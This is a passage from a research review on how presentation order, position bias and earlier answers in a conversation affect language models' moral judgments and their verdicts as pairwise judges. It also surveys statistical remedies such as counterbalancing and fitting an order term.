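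People seem to do better than models. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues, 2025), whose design Wasson and colleagues followed, found that the choices of all 28 participants were consistent with the loose test and the mixture test, though the version that allowed few errors performed poorly. The human and model results aren't directly comparable, because researchers estimate a person's probabilities from a limited number of repeated choices and so allow for sampling error, whereas a model's exact probabilities can fail a test by a tiny margin.

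### Reversing every pair

Reversing the order changed the outcome in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block. In the published rankings, 12 of the 26 had a different ranking in each order, 8 passed the loose test in only one order, and 6 failed it in both orders but with different circles. Of the four unchanged combinations, two had the same circle in both orders and two, both from GPT-5.2, had the same ranking. The result of the mixture test changed in 5 of the 30 combinations.

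The figure of 26 counts a swap between two neighbours in a ranking the same as a complete reversal. Counting how many of the 21 pairs changed places separates the models into two groups:

| Model | Blocks with a ranking in both orders | Pairs that changed places, by block |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 17, 20 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 18, 20 |
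| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 20 |

For GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, order mattered only at the margins of these rankings. For the other three models it turned the rankings almost upside down. These are Grok's two rankings of the fourth block, from worst to least bad:

| Rank | Original order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Running over a squirrel on purpose | Cancelling a blind date on seeing the woman |
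| 2 | Eating pizza off a dead body in a morgue | Ignoring a curfew |
| 3 | Telling a girlfriend she must change religion | Holding a bake sale for a husband's rival team |
| 4 | Cheating strangers at cards | Cheating strangers at cards |
| 5 | Ignoring a curfew | Telling a girlfriend she must change religion |
| 6 | Cancelling a blind date on seeing the woman | Running over a squirrel on purpose |
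| 7 | Holding a bake sale for a husband's rival team | Eating pizza off a dead body in a morgue |

If a model's ranking of two stories reverses when they are swapped, it has favoured the same number both times. In 18 of these 21 pairs, Grok's choice followed the number and not the story. The swap changes both a story's position and its number, so this test, unlike Huang's crossed design, can't separate a preference for a position from a preference for a number.

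A model could pass all three tests without reading the stories. Suppose it always answers "1", and the prompts show the squirrel before the cards, the cards before the curfew and the squirrel before the curfew. Its choices form a perfect ranking, and swapping the order within each pair produces the same ranking in reverse. Something close to this may have happened in Grok's first block. In the reversed order, Grok passed all three tests, including its only pass on the firm one. It ranked an American ambassador's jokes about the stupidity of Americans as the worst of the seven wrongs and a man preventing his wife from leaving home as the least bad. In the original order, the jokes ranked as the least bad and the man's act as the worst. A ranking from one order alone is therefore weak evidence that a model is weighing moral values.

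An error in matching the swapped answers back to the principles could also produce results that mirror each other this closely. Nothing in the paper suggests such an error, and GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek don't show the pattern. The raw probabilities are public, so other researchers can check.

### How averaging can create a ranking

Studies of models' moral views often average over prompts and orders before they report a result. A made-up example with the same three stories shows what this can do:

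| Chance of choosing | Squirrel over cards | Cards over curfew | Squirrel over curfew |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 90% | 80% | 30% |
| Second order | 30% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 60% |

In the first order, the model picks the squirrel over the cards, the cards over the curfew, and the curfew over the squirrel, which forms a cycle. In the second order, it reverses all three choices, which forms the opposite cycle. Both sets of choices fail the loose test and the mixture test. Their average passes both tests and ranks the squirrel first, the cards second and the curfew third, though the model followed that ranking in neither order. Wasson and colleagues call this an aggregation artifact.

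Averaging can also destroy a ranking. They give the example of one set with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 and another with 0.2, 0.9 and 0. Each fits a ranking, but their average (0.55, 0.75 and 0.45) is a circle. On the mixture test, averaging can turn a failure into a pass but never two passes into a failure, because the average of two mixtures of rankings is also a mixture of rankings. Opposite choices also pull the average towards 50%, and a set with every pair at 50% passes because an equal mix of any ranking and its reverse would produce it.

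When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 choice sets, all of the five models except Llama passed the loose test and the mixture test. Those four models' averaged rankings all had physical care first and loyalty last, much as most people's do. Gemini's averaged ranking was identical to GPT-5.2's, although Gemini had failed the mixture test in all 12 of its separate sets.

The averaged rankings of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok match none of the rankings from their separate sets. In Wasson and colleagues' table, GPT-5.2's averaged ranking matches the one it gave in the fourth block in both orders, although they say it matches none. An exact match is also a strict test with seven items. DeepSeek's and Grok's averaged rankings each differ from one of that model's separate rankings only by a swap of two neighbouring items. The average is a fair summary for DeepSeek, whose separate rankings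 were broadly similar, but it hides the fact that some of Grok's were near opposites.

The averages combine six levels of seriousness with two orders, so they don't show whether averaging over levels or over orders produced the tidy rankings. Averaging only the two orders within each block would have helped to separate these effects. Whether to average over orders depends on what the researcher wants to measure.

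The shared hierarchy may also reflect the stories more than the principles. The panel rated the physical-care story as more serious than the loyalty story in every block. In the fourth block, it gave running over the squirrel 3.2 out of 5 for wrongness and the bake sale 1.9. A model that ranked the acts only by how bad each one was would put physical care first and loyalty last without giving physical care any general priority. This problem affects the order of the principles, but not the finding that reversing the pairs changed that order.

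In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025), Llama 2 and Llama 3 models chose between gambles, and only 11 of 600 tests showed substantial evidence against transitivity. That result looks less reassuring given the order effects above, because the researchers pooled the two orders before testing. A model that always chose the first gamble shown would have chosen each gamble in a pair 50% of the time and passed the transitivity tests.

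### Evidence for several rankings

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, are more favourable to a mixture. They asked seven open-weight models which of two people a runaway car should kill. The people were drawn from 50 characters in the Moral Machine experiment, and the question was put in four wordings and both orders. One ranking plus random error could not explain the choices, even within a single wording and order. For instance, GPT-OSS-20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

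Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of rankings often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did. On the moral task, six of the seven models were best described by the equivalent of about two to five rankings. This is compatible with the 13 passes out of 60 on the test by Wasson and colleagues. That test requires a mixture to reproduce every probability exactly, and a mixture can predict better than one ranking without doing so.

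### First-token answers and reasoning

Reading the first token assumes that its probabilities reflect the answer the model would give in a full reply. The format caused little trouble, since "1" and "2" together received at least 98% of the probability on average in every model. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) also found that first-token probabilities closely tracked repeated answers to survey questions with fixed options, but warned against substituting them for open-ended answers or complex reasoning. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared first-token probabilities with two alternatives, the probabilities of whole answers and generated text. They found that the values inferred with all three methods varied greatly with the prompt and the presentation of the options.

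Wasson and colleagues' method needs token probabilities, so they left out Claude, which does not provide them. They also switched reasoning off in the models they tested, because they could not extract the probabilities after a model had reasoned. Their results describe immediate answers, and reasoning might make the rankings more stable. In Huang's experiments, reasoning nearly removed the position effect in one Claude model but left the word effect in place.

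Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models on economic and moral choices. They counted how often a model picked the same option in both orders and how often its choices avoided cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Models that reasoned before answering did consistently better on the paper's tests of rational choice. But some of the moral questions were easy, such as whether it is better to tell a lie that saves a life or a truth that results in a death. Success on those does not show that reasoning would make a model more consistent when it ranks wrongs such as cheating at cards, breaking a curfew or cancelling a date.

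## Arguments and earlier answers in a conversation with a model

Most of the model tests described so far put everything the model needed into a single prompt. But people who want advice often describe a problem, read the reply, and then mention something they had left out. A chat system gives the model the whole conversation before each reply, so the next answer can depend on when each reason came up and on what the model has already said.

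### Reasons for and against in one message or two

Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, simulated such conversations using 200 dilemmas. Half were everyday problems, and half were riskier decisions that an AI agent might face. Each had a situation, a proposed action, one reason for it and one reason against it. In one, a person with a small budget needs supplies for a charity event and asks whether to buy them from a dollar store. The reason for buying them there is the low price, and the reason against is that they are made in sweatshops.

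The researchers scripted the user's messages. In half the conversations, the user gave both reasons in the first message, and in the other half, the user gave one reason first and the other after the model had replied. Every conversation ended with the question "So what do I do?" Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored the final advice on a nine-point scale from −1 (definitely do not do it) to +1 (definitely do it). On a sample of answers, its scores exactly matched those of human raters 86% of the time, while the two raters matched each other 94% of the time.

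The 48,000 conversations come from combining the dilemmas with four models, two orders, one or two messages, and several additions. The user stated no opinion, favoured the action or opposed it, and later added nothing, a relevant new fact or a remark about the weather. The new fact and the weather remark each also had a version in capital letters. Only 3,200 conversations contained just the two reasons, and the results for order are averaged over all the variations.

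Reversing the order of the two reasons switched the recommendation between acting and not acting in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. The table shows average effects in log-odds, where a shift of 0.5 raises the chance that the advice lies above a given point on the scale from 50% to about 62%. The first two columns of figures show how far the advice moved towards the action when the reason for it came last instead of first. The final column shows the effect of the user's stated opinion for comparison.

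| Model | Both reasons in one message | Reasons in separate messages | User favours the action rather than opposing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.02 |

The shift was significant in all four models when the two reasons came in separate messages, but in none when both came in one message. The difference between the two kinds of conversation was also highly significant when Tennant and colleagues pooled the models. However, the average shift for a single message could be near zero because reversals in opposite directions cancel out, as can happen with annotators who pick each slot equally often.

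Compared with giving both reasons in one message in the same order, leaving the objection for a second message made the advice less favourable to the action in every model, by 0.20 to 0.33. Leaving the supporting reason for a second message made the advice significantly more favourable only in Gemini 3.1 Pro (by 0.28) and GPT-5.4 Pro (by 0.21). In Claude Opus 4.6, this had almost no effect (0.02), so nearly all of its order effect came from objections left for the second message.

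On average, the second reason had more influence than the first, even though the model had given advice based on the first before it received the second. A strong tendency to stand by that advice would have given the first reason more influence.

### Whether a later message counts as emphasis

A model might be right to give extra weight to a reason that comes up later. Suppose the model advises against buying the sweatshop goods and the user then writes that the charity has very little money. A friend who had given the same advice might take this reply to mean that the user cares a great deal about the event, or that the advice overlooked something important. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a user who raises a new consideration in a later turn may be trying to persuade the model.

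The second message sometimes contained important facts too. In one dilemma, a guest at a resort asks whether to expose the management's unethical practices. In one order, the model is not told until the second message that the management is exploiting local people and destroying the environment. A model can reasonably change its advice at that point. But the final question comes after both messages, when the model has the same facts in either order, so missing information cannot explain a difference in the final advice between the two orders.

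Models can also treat the timing of a reason as evidence about the user. When the resort guest later added that armed guards were searching everyone's luggage, the timing made this reason less persuasive to Claude Opus 4.6, which objected that "each round of this conversation has escalated constraints to justify inaction".

The effect of stated opinions offers a rough test of the emphasis explanation, in which a model treats a late reason as a hint about what the user wants. In the Gemini and GPT models, the order of the reasons moved the advice about as much as the user's opinion did, which fits this explanation. But Claude's advice shifted with the order of the reasons and did not respond measurably to the opinion. If Claude had treated the later reason as a hint, it should have responded at least as much to an explicit opinion. The comparison is imperfect because users gave their opinion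 near the start of the conversation, where it may have had less influence than a late remark.

Emphasis justifies an order effect better for some questions than for others. How much the user cares about the charity event may bear on what she should do, but not on whether a school counsellor was wrong to tell the police what a pupil had confided to her. An experiment could remove most of the ambiguity by having the user say that she forgot to mention the second point and that it matters no more to her than the first.

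### How many reversals would have happened anyway

Some of the 13% to 22% of recommendations that reversed might have changed even if the order had stayed the same. Tennant and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls how random their answers are, to zero. They note that commercial models still vary somewhat at that setting, but they ran each conversation only once because of the cost. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva got inconsistent verdicts from identical prompts, which suggests that ordinary variation could account for a substantial part of the reversals, although they used different models and questions.

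Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, found that this variation also depends on the verdict. In their dilemmas, honesty has a downside, such as losing a pay rise by admitting that a colleague did the work. The models reasoned about each dilemma five times at a temperature of 1. Recommendations to deceive often switched to honesty on another run, while recommendations to be honest rarely changed. A single background rate for all dilemmas would therefore be misleading, so researchers would need to repeat each dilemma in its original order.

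Even an exact repetition might not be a fair baseline. At a temperature of zero, repeating a conversation mostly produces the same replies, but any change of wording can change the model's first reply, and the rest of the conversation builds on that reply. Splitting the same reasons over two messages, without changing their order, altered the recommendation in 10% to 24% of cases, about as often as reversing them did.

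The remarks about the weather could provide a better baseline, since they change the conversation without adding anything relevant. They moved the average advice by less than 0.03 on a scale from −1 to +1. This average doesn't show what share of individual recommendations reversed, which is the figure to compare with 13% to 22%.

However, random variation cannot explain the average shift towards the later reason, because chance reversals would go both ways and largely cancel out over thousands of conversations. The evidence that separate messages produce a recency effect is therefore stronger than the evidence about how many verdicts the effect changes.

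### Evidence of guilt first or last

The emphasis explanation is less likely to apply to a criminal case file, because nobody is replying to the model's advice. Bessis and colleagues used six simplified Polish criminal cases. Each began with the charges, followed by one part suggesting guilt and one suggesting innocence, in either order. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 each gave 720 final ratings of the probability of guilt, from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). These were compared with 715 ratings from an earlier study of 120 Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and laypeople.

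In some trials the judge gave a rating only at the end. In others the judge also gave one after the first part of the evidence. For the models, this earlier rating stayed in the conversation.

| Judge | One rating: evidence of guilt first → last | With an earlier rating: evidence of guilt first → last |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.54 → 5.38 | 4.00 → 5.77 |
| GPT-4o | 3.54 → 4.77 | 4.24 → 6.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 → 5.02 | 4.75 → 5.35 |

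People, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 all gave higher ratings when the evidence of guilt came last. The gap was at least as large for GPT-4o as for people, and at most about a third as large for GPT-5.2. Repeating the experiment with less random settings gave almost the same pattern, so sampling noise is not the cause.

It is less clear whether GPT-5.2 shows an order effect when it reads all the evidence before giving any rating, because the gap there is only 0.23 points. The computer drew the cases at random, and some made the defendant look far guiltier than others, so an uneven mix of cases could easily produce a gap of that size in the raw averages. The analysis by Bessis and colleagues accounts for the case and confirms an order effect for GPT-5.2, but it combines both kinds of trial. If the effect in single-rating trials is close to zero, it would resemble what Tennant and colleagues found when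 the reasons were all in one message. GPT-4o's gap of 1.23 shows that order can affect a model's rating even when it reads all the material at once.

Bessis and colleagues argue that order should make no difference here, because under the rules of probability a judge who updates on two pieces of evidence reaches the same conclusion whichever comes first. They suggest that models may have learned from ordinary writing that later statements often correct or conclude earlier ones. A reader might then reasonably suspect that a file ending with evidence of guilt comes from someone who thinks the defendant is guilty, but that would be a mistake in this experiment because the order was random.

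Changing the instructions did little to help. One prompt told the models to act as a legal expert, another to reason carefully and take their time, and a third to be prepared to justify their rating. In GPT-4o, only the instruction to reason carefully clearly reduced the gap, by 0.32 points from an average of about 1.5. In GPT-5.2, the instruction to be prepared to justify the rating increased the gap by 0.39 points, roughly doubling it, and the other two prompts made no clear difference. None of the prompts asked the models to write out their reasoning before the rating, so the experiment did not test whether that would help.

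### The effect of an earlier rating

The last column of the table also shows that the order gap was larger in all three groups when an earlier rating stayed in view. People seem to have moved away from their first rating. Those who had just rated the evidence of guilt presumably gave a high number, and their final ratings were lower than those of people who rated only once. The pattern reversed for those who had just rated the evidence of innocence. Bessis and colleagues describe this as giving even more influence to the evidence that came last.

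In GPT-4o, by contrast, an earlier rating raised the final rating in both orders, by 0.70 points when the evidence of guilt came first and by 1.27 when it came last. If the model's first ratings followed the evidence, the final rating moved towards the earlier one when the evidence of guilt came first and away from it when that evidence came last. Neither assimilation nor contrast describes both results. In GPT-5.2, the earlier rating raised the final one by about a third of a point when the evidence of guilt came last and had almost no effect in the other order.

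Asking for a first rating in these trials gave the model an earlier number to refer to, and it also made the model stop halfway through the evidence to respond. Bessis and colleagues suggest replacing the first rating with a question unrelated to guilt. If the final ratings still changed, the interruption would be enough to explain the change.

### How often two answers disagree

An earlier rating of the same defendant is still not the same as an earlier verdict on another case. In the human trolley experiments, a verdict on one case affected the verdict on a different one. A simple way to look for this in a model is to ask two questions in both orders and compare how often it says "yes" to each. The QQ equality offers a second comparison, based on how often the two answers disagree:

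$$P(\text{answers differ, A asked first}) = P(\text{answers differ, B asked first})$$

The QQ ("quantum question") equality follows from a model of survey answers that uses the mathematics of quantum measurement but does not assume quantum processes in the brain. In the Clinton-Gore poll, the chance that a respondent gave different answers about the two men was 0.221 in one order and 0.225 in the other, although each man's rating depended on the order. According to Kang, the equality holds approximately in 72 datasets, most of them from national surveys.

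A habit of sometimes repeating the previous answer can produce the same equality without quantum mathematics. Suppose 50% of people say "yes" to question A when it comes first, and 70% say "yes" to question B when it comes first. On the second question, each person has a 40% chance of repeating their first answer and otherwise answers as if the question had come first. The "yes" rate for A rises to 58% when it comes second, and the rate for B falls to 62%, but the two answers differ 30% of the time in both orders. Kang proves that the equality holds for any starting rates, so it cannot be used to tell which kind of process produced the data.

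Violations can be more informative. If people repeat "no" more readily than "yes", the formula for the difference is

$$P(\text{differ, A first}) - P(\text{differ, B first}) = (r_{\text{no}} - r_{\text{yes}})(p_A - p_B)$$

where $r_{\text{no}}$ and $r_{\text{yes}}$ are the chances of automatically repeating each answer, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the "yes" rates when each question comes first. Let A be whether to divert the trolley in Switch and B whether to push the man in Push, with "yes" rates of 70% and 20%. If people repeat a "no" 60% of the time and a "yes" 20% of the time, their answers differ in 47% of cases when Switch comes first and in 27% when Push comes first.

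Human trolley judgments seem to be uneven in this way. In the Göttingen experiment with five cases, people repeated a "no" far more often than a "yes". The equality that fits many opinion polls is therefore a poor guide to what a model should do with moral cases. A model that violates this equality might simply carry a "no" forward more readily than a "yes", as people do.

### A pilot with near-certain answers

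Kang tested the equality on Qwen3-4B, a small model with downloadable weights, using 18 pairs of questions. Ten came from past surveys. Three were copies with different names, such as Tony Blair and Gordon Brown in place of Clinton and Gore. The other five were new questions that called for a judgment, such as which job candidates should get an interview.

After the first question, the program reads the probability of each possible answer. It then makes two copies of the conversation, one in which the model has answered "yes" and one in which it has answered "no", and asks the second question in both. Researchers cannot do this with people. To get the probability of each pair of answers, the program multiplies the probability of the first answer by the probability of the second answer in that copy. It then repeats the procedure with the questions in the opposite order.

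Nearly all the answers were too close to certainty to be useful. Kang called a pair saturated if the model gave one of the two answers a probability above 99% in more than half the measurements. Of the 18 pairs, 17 were saturated. Telling the model to answer as an average American adult in the year of the survey hardly helped, since 7 of the 8 pairs tested this way were still saturated.

A poll contains many people who disagree, so a change of order can shift its percentages gradually. A nearly certain model behaves more like a single respondent, whose answer either stays the same or flips. The equality can therefore hold or fail for reasons largely unrelated to how strongly one answer influences another. For one pair of questions, the model said "no" to both every time in one order. In the other order, it said "yes" to both 39% of the time and "no" to both otherwise. The two answers never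 differed, so the equality held exactly even though order moved each "yes" rate by 39 points.

That 39% was an average of two very different results. For most pairs the model had to answer "A" or "B", and Kang tested both ways of assigning the letters to the answers. For this pair, the share of double "yes" answers was about 68% with one assignment and 9% with the other. The assignment mattered just as much for Clinton and Gore. With one assignment, the chance of disagreement was 0.56 higher when the second politician came first, and with the other it was 0.92 lower. Among people, the chance of disagreement had differed by only 0.004 between the two orders.

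Thirteen of the 18 pairs violated the equality by more than 0.02, the margin Kang had set in advance. These failures show that order and labels strongly affected this model's answers, but they don't explain why.

One of the new pairs comes closer to a case order effect. A short text described two applicants for a software job, one with a two-year gap in employment and one who had changed jobs five times in six years. The model recommended interviewing the applicant with the gap equally often in both orders. It recommended interviewing the applicant who had changed jobs 56 percentage points less often when that question came second, so the effect was one-sided, as in the human trolley results. The text had described both applicants at the start, so the model learned no new facts about them from the earlier question. But this result comes from one pair of questions and one small model. The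 model answered "yes" or "no" in a single arrangement, so a bias towards one of those words might have contributed.

### Dilemmas that get harder at every step

Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Staircase of Ethics*, tested nine models on 3,302 moral dilemmas written by GPT-4o, each a story in five steps. At each step the model chose between two actions, and the prompt included all the previous steps and the model's choices in them. In one story, a person short of money finds a wallet full of cash. A stranger then demands it, a distressed person claims it for a child's medical treatment, that person threatens violence, and finally a police officer asks for it.

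The researchers labelled each action with the value it served, such as care, fairness or loyalty, and counted how often the models chose it. The models' preferences changed from the first step to the last. On a scale from −0.5 to +0.5, where zero means no preference, Gemini 2.0 Flash's preference for fairness rose from 0.03 to 0.18. Llama 3 chose loyalty over sanctity 22% of the time at the first step and 59% at the last.

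These changes do not show that earlier answers influenced later ones. The instructions to GPT-4o called for a basic conflict at the first step and a crisis at the fifth, so the later steps were always more severe and described different situations. Wu and colleagues report no version with the steps reversed or shuffled. A model with no memory of its earlier choices could produce the same changes by responding to each new situation.

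Shuffling would be difficult anyway, because each step continues the story and some steps assume a particular choice. The fourth step of the wallet story begins with the person refusing to hand over the wallet, even if the model chose to hand it over at the third. In that case, the conversation contains both the model's choice and a story that contradicts it.

Position bias may also make the results harder to interpret. In the wallet story, the first option always means keeping the money or giving the wallet to whoever asks, and the second always means returning it to the owner or refusing to hand it over. A model that tended to choose the first option, or that repeated the letter of its previous answer, would appear to have a steady moral attitude.

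Wu and colleagues also showed the models each step on its own, which could isolate the effect of earlier steps because it removes the history and keeps the severity the same. They describe the choices without history as short-term and focused on care, and those with history as more adaptable and coherent over the whole story. However, they give no figures for this comparison, and removing the history also removes facts that a reader needs. A step that begins with a stranger seeing "you holding the wallet" makes less sense without an explanation of where the wallet came from.

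### The missing trolley experiment

No study appears to have run the closest counterpart to the human experiments, in which a model would judge Switch and Push in both orders, with its first answer still in the conversation when it reads the second case. Kang searched the literature up to July 2026 and found no earlier test of the QQ equality on language models that kept the first answer in the conversation. His own questions did not include trolley cases.

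One reason for the gap is that researchers usually try to keep earlier cases from influencing later ones. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models hundreds of moral scenarios and started a new session for each to avoid "context contamination". Huang did the same. This is sensible for measuring judgments of single cases, but it makes sequence effects impossible to observe.

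A trolley test could go further than the human experiments. As in the pilot on Qwen3-4B, researchers could insert either answer about Push into the conversation before asking about Switch. If approval of Switch fell after a "no" but not after a "yes", the earlier verdict would be influencing the later one. If approval fell equally after both, reading about Push would be enough to lower it, whatever the model had answered. A third version could present Push without asking for a verdict, as Wiegmann and Okan did when they tested people with the surgeon case.

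The standard trolley cases would not be ideal material. Training data almost certainly includes a great deal of discussion of them and the usual verdicts, which models might repeat regardless of the order in which the cases are presented. New cases with the same structure would reduce this problem. Philosophers who knew the original cases were no less affected by order, but nobody knows whether the same is true of models.

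Yes-or-no answers can also hide an order effect. In Himmelreich's tests, o3-mini approved of diverting the trolley in every trial, whether the prompt listed "yes" or "no" first. If a model is that certain, its approval might weaken considerably after Push without any "yes" changing to "no". Ratings on a scale, like those in most of the human experiments, would be more likely to detect the change.

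## Randomizing, counterbalancing and modelling order

Anyone who runs such a trolley test or collects preference labels has to choose which orders to use and what to do when different orders produce different answers. Each of the main remedies deals with some order effects and leaves others in place.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random placement within a pair | A systematic advantage for either response | Reversals on single pairs, weakened preferences | Almost none |
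| Showing each pair both ways | The same advantage, exactly balanced for every pair | Weakened preferences, if the results are averaged | Twice as many judgments |
| A separate random item order for each annotator | Errors that everyone shares because they saw the same sequence | Extra noise, drift over a session | Little |
| A fresh context for each model query | Sequence effects | Position bias | Repeated instructions |
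| Analysing only first-position answers | Sequence effects | Position bias | Most of the data |
| Fitting an order term | Average position bias and the weakening it causes | Sequence effects, bias that varies between pairs | Recorded positions, extra uncertainty |

None of these methods changes the order of arguments within a case or response. To balance that order, a researcher has to write a reversed version.

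### Placing two responses

If chance decides which response comes first, position bias helps each response about equally often. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that showing each response first equally often overall does not guarantee this. Suppose one judge always sees a new model's response on the left and another always sees it on the right. The response appears on each side half the time, but if only the first judge favours the left, the new model still gains. Order therefore has to be balanced for each judge and each comparison.

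Showing every pair in both orders guarantees this balance and reveals which verdicts flip, but a fixed number of judgments then covers only half as many pairs. The effect on the resulting ranking can be small. In *LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Manakul and Gales, 2023), a language model ranked news summaries for coherence. With the same number of queries, judging fewer pairs in both orders gave a correlation with human ratings only about 0.01 lower than judging more pairs once each.

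Researchers can estimate the flip rate with fewer judgments by repeating only a random sample of pairs in reverse order, as the *PARIKSHA* study did with a tenth of its pairs. If 200 of 1,000 repeated verdicts flip, the estimated flip rate is 20%, give or take about 2.5 percentage points.

### Combining the two orders

Suppose a model prefers response A with probability 0.70 when A comes first and 0.40 when A comes second. A researcher could average the two, which gives 0.55. She could instead take the likelier answer in each order, notice that it is A in one and B in the other, and record a tie. Or she could report the gap of 0.30 as a measure of how much order matters. Here are the results for this model and three others:

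| Chance of choosing A when first | When second | Average | Likelier answers combined | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 | Tie | 0.30 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | A | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.55 | Tie | 0.80 |
| 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.73 | Tie | 0.50 |

The average is the same for the first three models, although order has no effect on the second and a very large effect on the third. Recording a tie shows the contradiction but not how strongly the fourth model favours A. The gap alone doesn't show which response a model prefers. Together, the average and the gap are enough to recover the original probabilities (0.55 plus or minus 0.15). Huang calculates both for each pair of reversed questions.

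Some methods remove the gap before fitting scores. In the first row, the model gives A a probability of 0.70 when A is first and gives B a probability of 0.60 when B is first. These should add up to 1, not 1.30. *Who can we trust?* (2026) adjusts such probabilities so that the two orders agree, then fits a Bradley-Terry model. The original values are still worth keeping, since the adjusted ones no longer show how biased the judge was.

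Probabilities also carry information that a single answer lacks. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), averaging a judge's possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, was more accurate than taking the most likely answer in 92 of 120 cases.

Many judges, including all human ones, give only answers. If the model in the first row answers once in each order, independently, it chooses A both times in 28% of trials, chooses B both times in 18%, and gives contradictory answers in 54%. A's win rate is again 55% if each contradiction counts as half a win for both responses, and 61% if contradictions are discarded.

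If the order term $b$ is the same for every pair, discarding the pairs whose winner changes with the order removes its effect. Among the remaining pairs, the log-odds that the winner is A are the sum of the log-odds in the two orders, $(d + b) + (d - b) = 2d$. Every score difference doubles, so a developer can correct the fitted scores by halving them. The uneven shrinkage that averaging causes is harder to undo.

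Discarding pairs on which a model's judgment changes with answer order loses data. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the answers in 1,120 pairs and got inconsistent judgments on 25.3% of them from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% from Qwen3-4B and 76.2% from Llama 3 8B. Llama would be left with less than a quarter of its pairs.

Verdicts that stay the same in both orders can be very consistent with one another. Zarei and colleagues looked at sets of three summaries for which a judge had picked the same winner in both orders on all three pairs. At most 1.7% of these sets contained a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But for some judges and prompt layouts, fewer than 170 of the 800 sets qualified, so we can infer little from this result about the comparisons where order changed the verdict.

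### Fitting an order term

A model with an order term uses every verdict and estimates the preference and the position bias separately. Liu and colleagues estimate each judge's sensitivity, meaning how strongly its choices respond to differences in quality, and show that the order term can matter even when every pair appears in both orders. If a judge picks the first of two equally good responses 90% of the time, averaging over both orders makes it look only about 36% as sensitive to small differences as it is.

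The loss was usually much smaller in practice. Across 15 model judges, averaging the two orders typically left sensitivity at 93% of the value estimated with an order term, but for Llama 4 Scout it was 54%. Adding the order term changed which three judges ranked lowest in three of the four datasets that Liu and colleagues analysed, so teams that drop the least sensitive judges could drop the wrong ones if they rely on averaging.

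The model needs a separate position term for each judge, because position effects vary between judges. On one set of news summaries, *BayesJudge* estimated effects of −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, where negative numbers mean a bias towards the summary shown second.

Adjusting for position cannot recover a preference that rarely affects a judge's choices. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first response in more than 99% of the judgments that Liu and colleagues could match across orders, and its estimated sensitivity was still zero after they adjusted for position.

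Adding bias terms to a model can also make its results worse when there is no bias to correct. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports a simulation with an unbiased judge in which a model with bias terms found 79% of the best items and a model without them found 86%. The model with bias terms estimated the effects of both position and a feature such as length, so the order term may not have caused the loss.

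### Whether correction improves agreement with people

Removing position bias makes a judge more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. In *LCES*, Shibata and Miyamura (2025) tested whether correcting for this bias brought essay scores closer to human ones. Five language models compared pairs of essays in both orders, and a separate program turned the results into scores. If the two answers for a pair contradicted each other, or either was a tie, the corrected label was a tie.

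ASAP is a collection of school essays, and TOEFL11 is a collection of essays by non-native English speakers. Agreement is scored on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, with large disagreements counting more than small ones.

| Model | ASAP: judgments changed by swapping | ASAP: agreement, uncorrected → corrected | TOEFL11: judgments changed by swapping | TOEFL11: agreement, uncorrected → corrected |
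|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 42.8% | 0.611 → 0.617 | 51.4% | 0.510 → 0.536 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.8% | 0.630 → 0.635 | 39.0% | 0.588 → 0.608 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6% | 0.661 → 0.670 | 23.8% | 0.628 → 0.633 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.8% | 0.633 → 0.630 | 10.5% | 0.664 → 0.658 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 0.649 → 0.653 | 17.0% | 0.648 → 0.645 |

On TOEFL11, the two least consistent models gained the most. The pattern is weak on ASAP, where Mistral changed 42.8% of its judgments but gained only 0.006. GPT-4o-mini agreed slightly less with people after correction on both collections. Many of these changes are small enough to be noise. The correction needs two queries per pair, and the experiment doesn't show whether using the extra queries on new pairs would have helped as much.

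Liusie and colleagues corrected the verdicts of judges that had compared every pair in both orders. Their method adjusts the probability a response needs to win until the first and second positions each win half the time. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.95 when A is first, and gives B a probability of 0.80 when B is first. With a threshold of 0.5, whichever response comes first wins. If the first response instead needs 0.90 to win, A wins in both orders.

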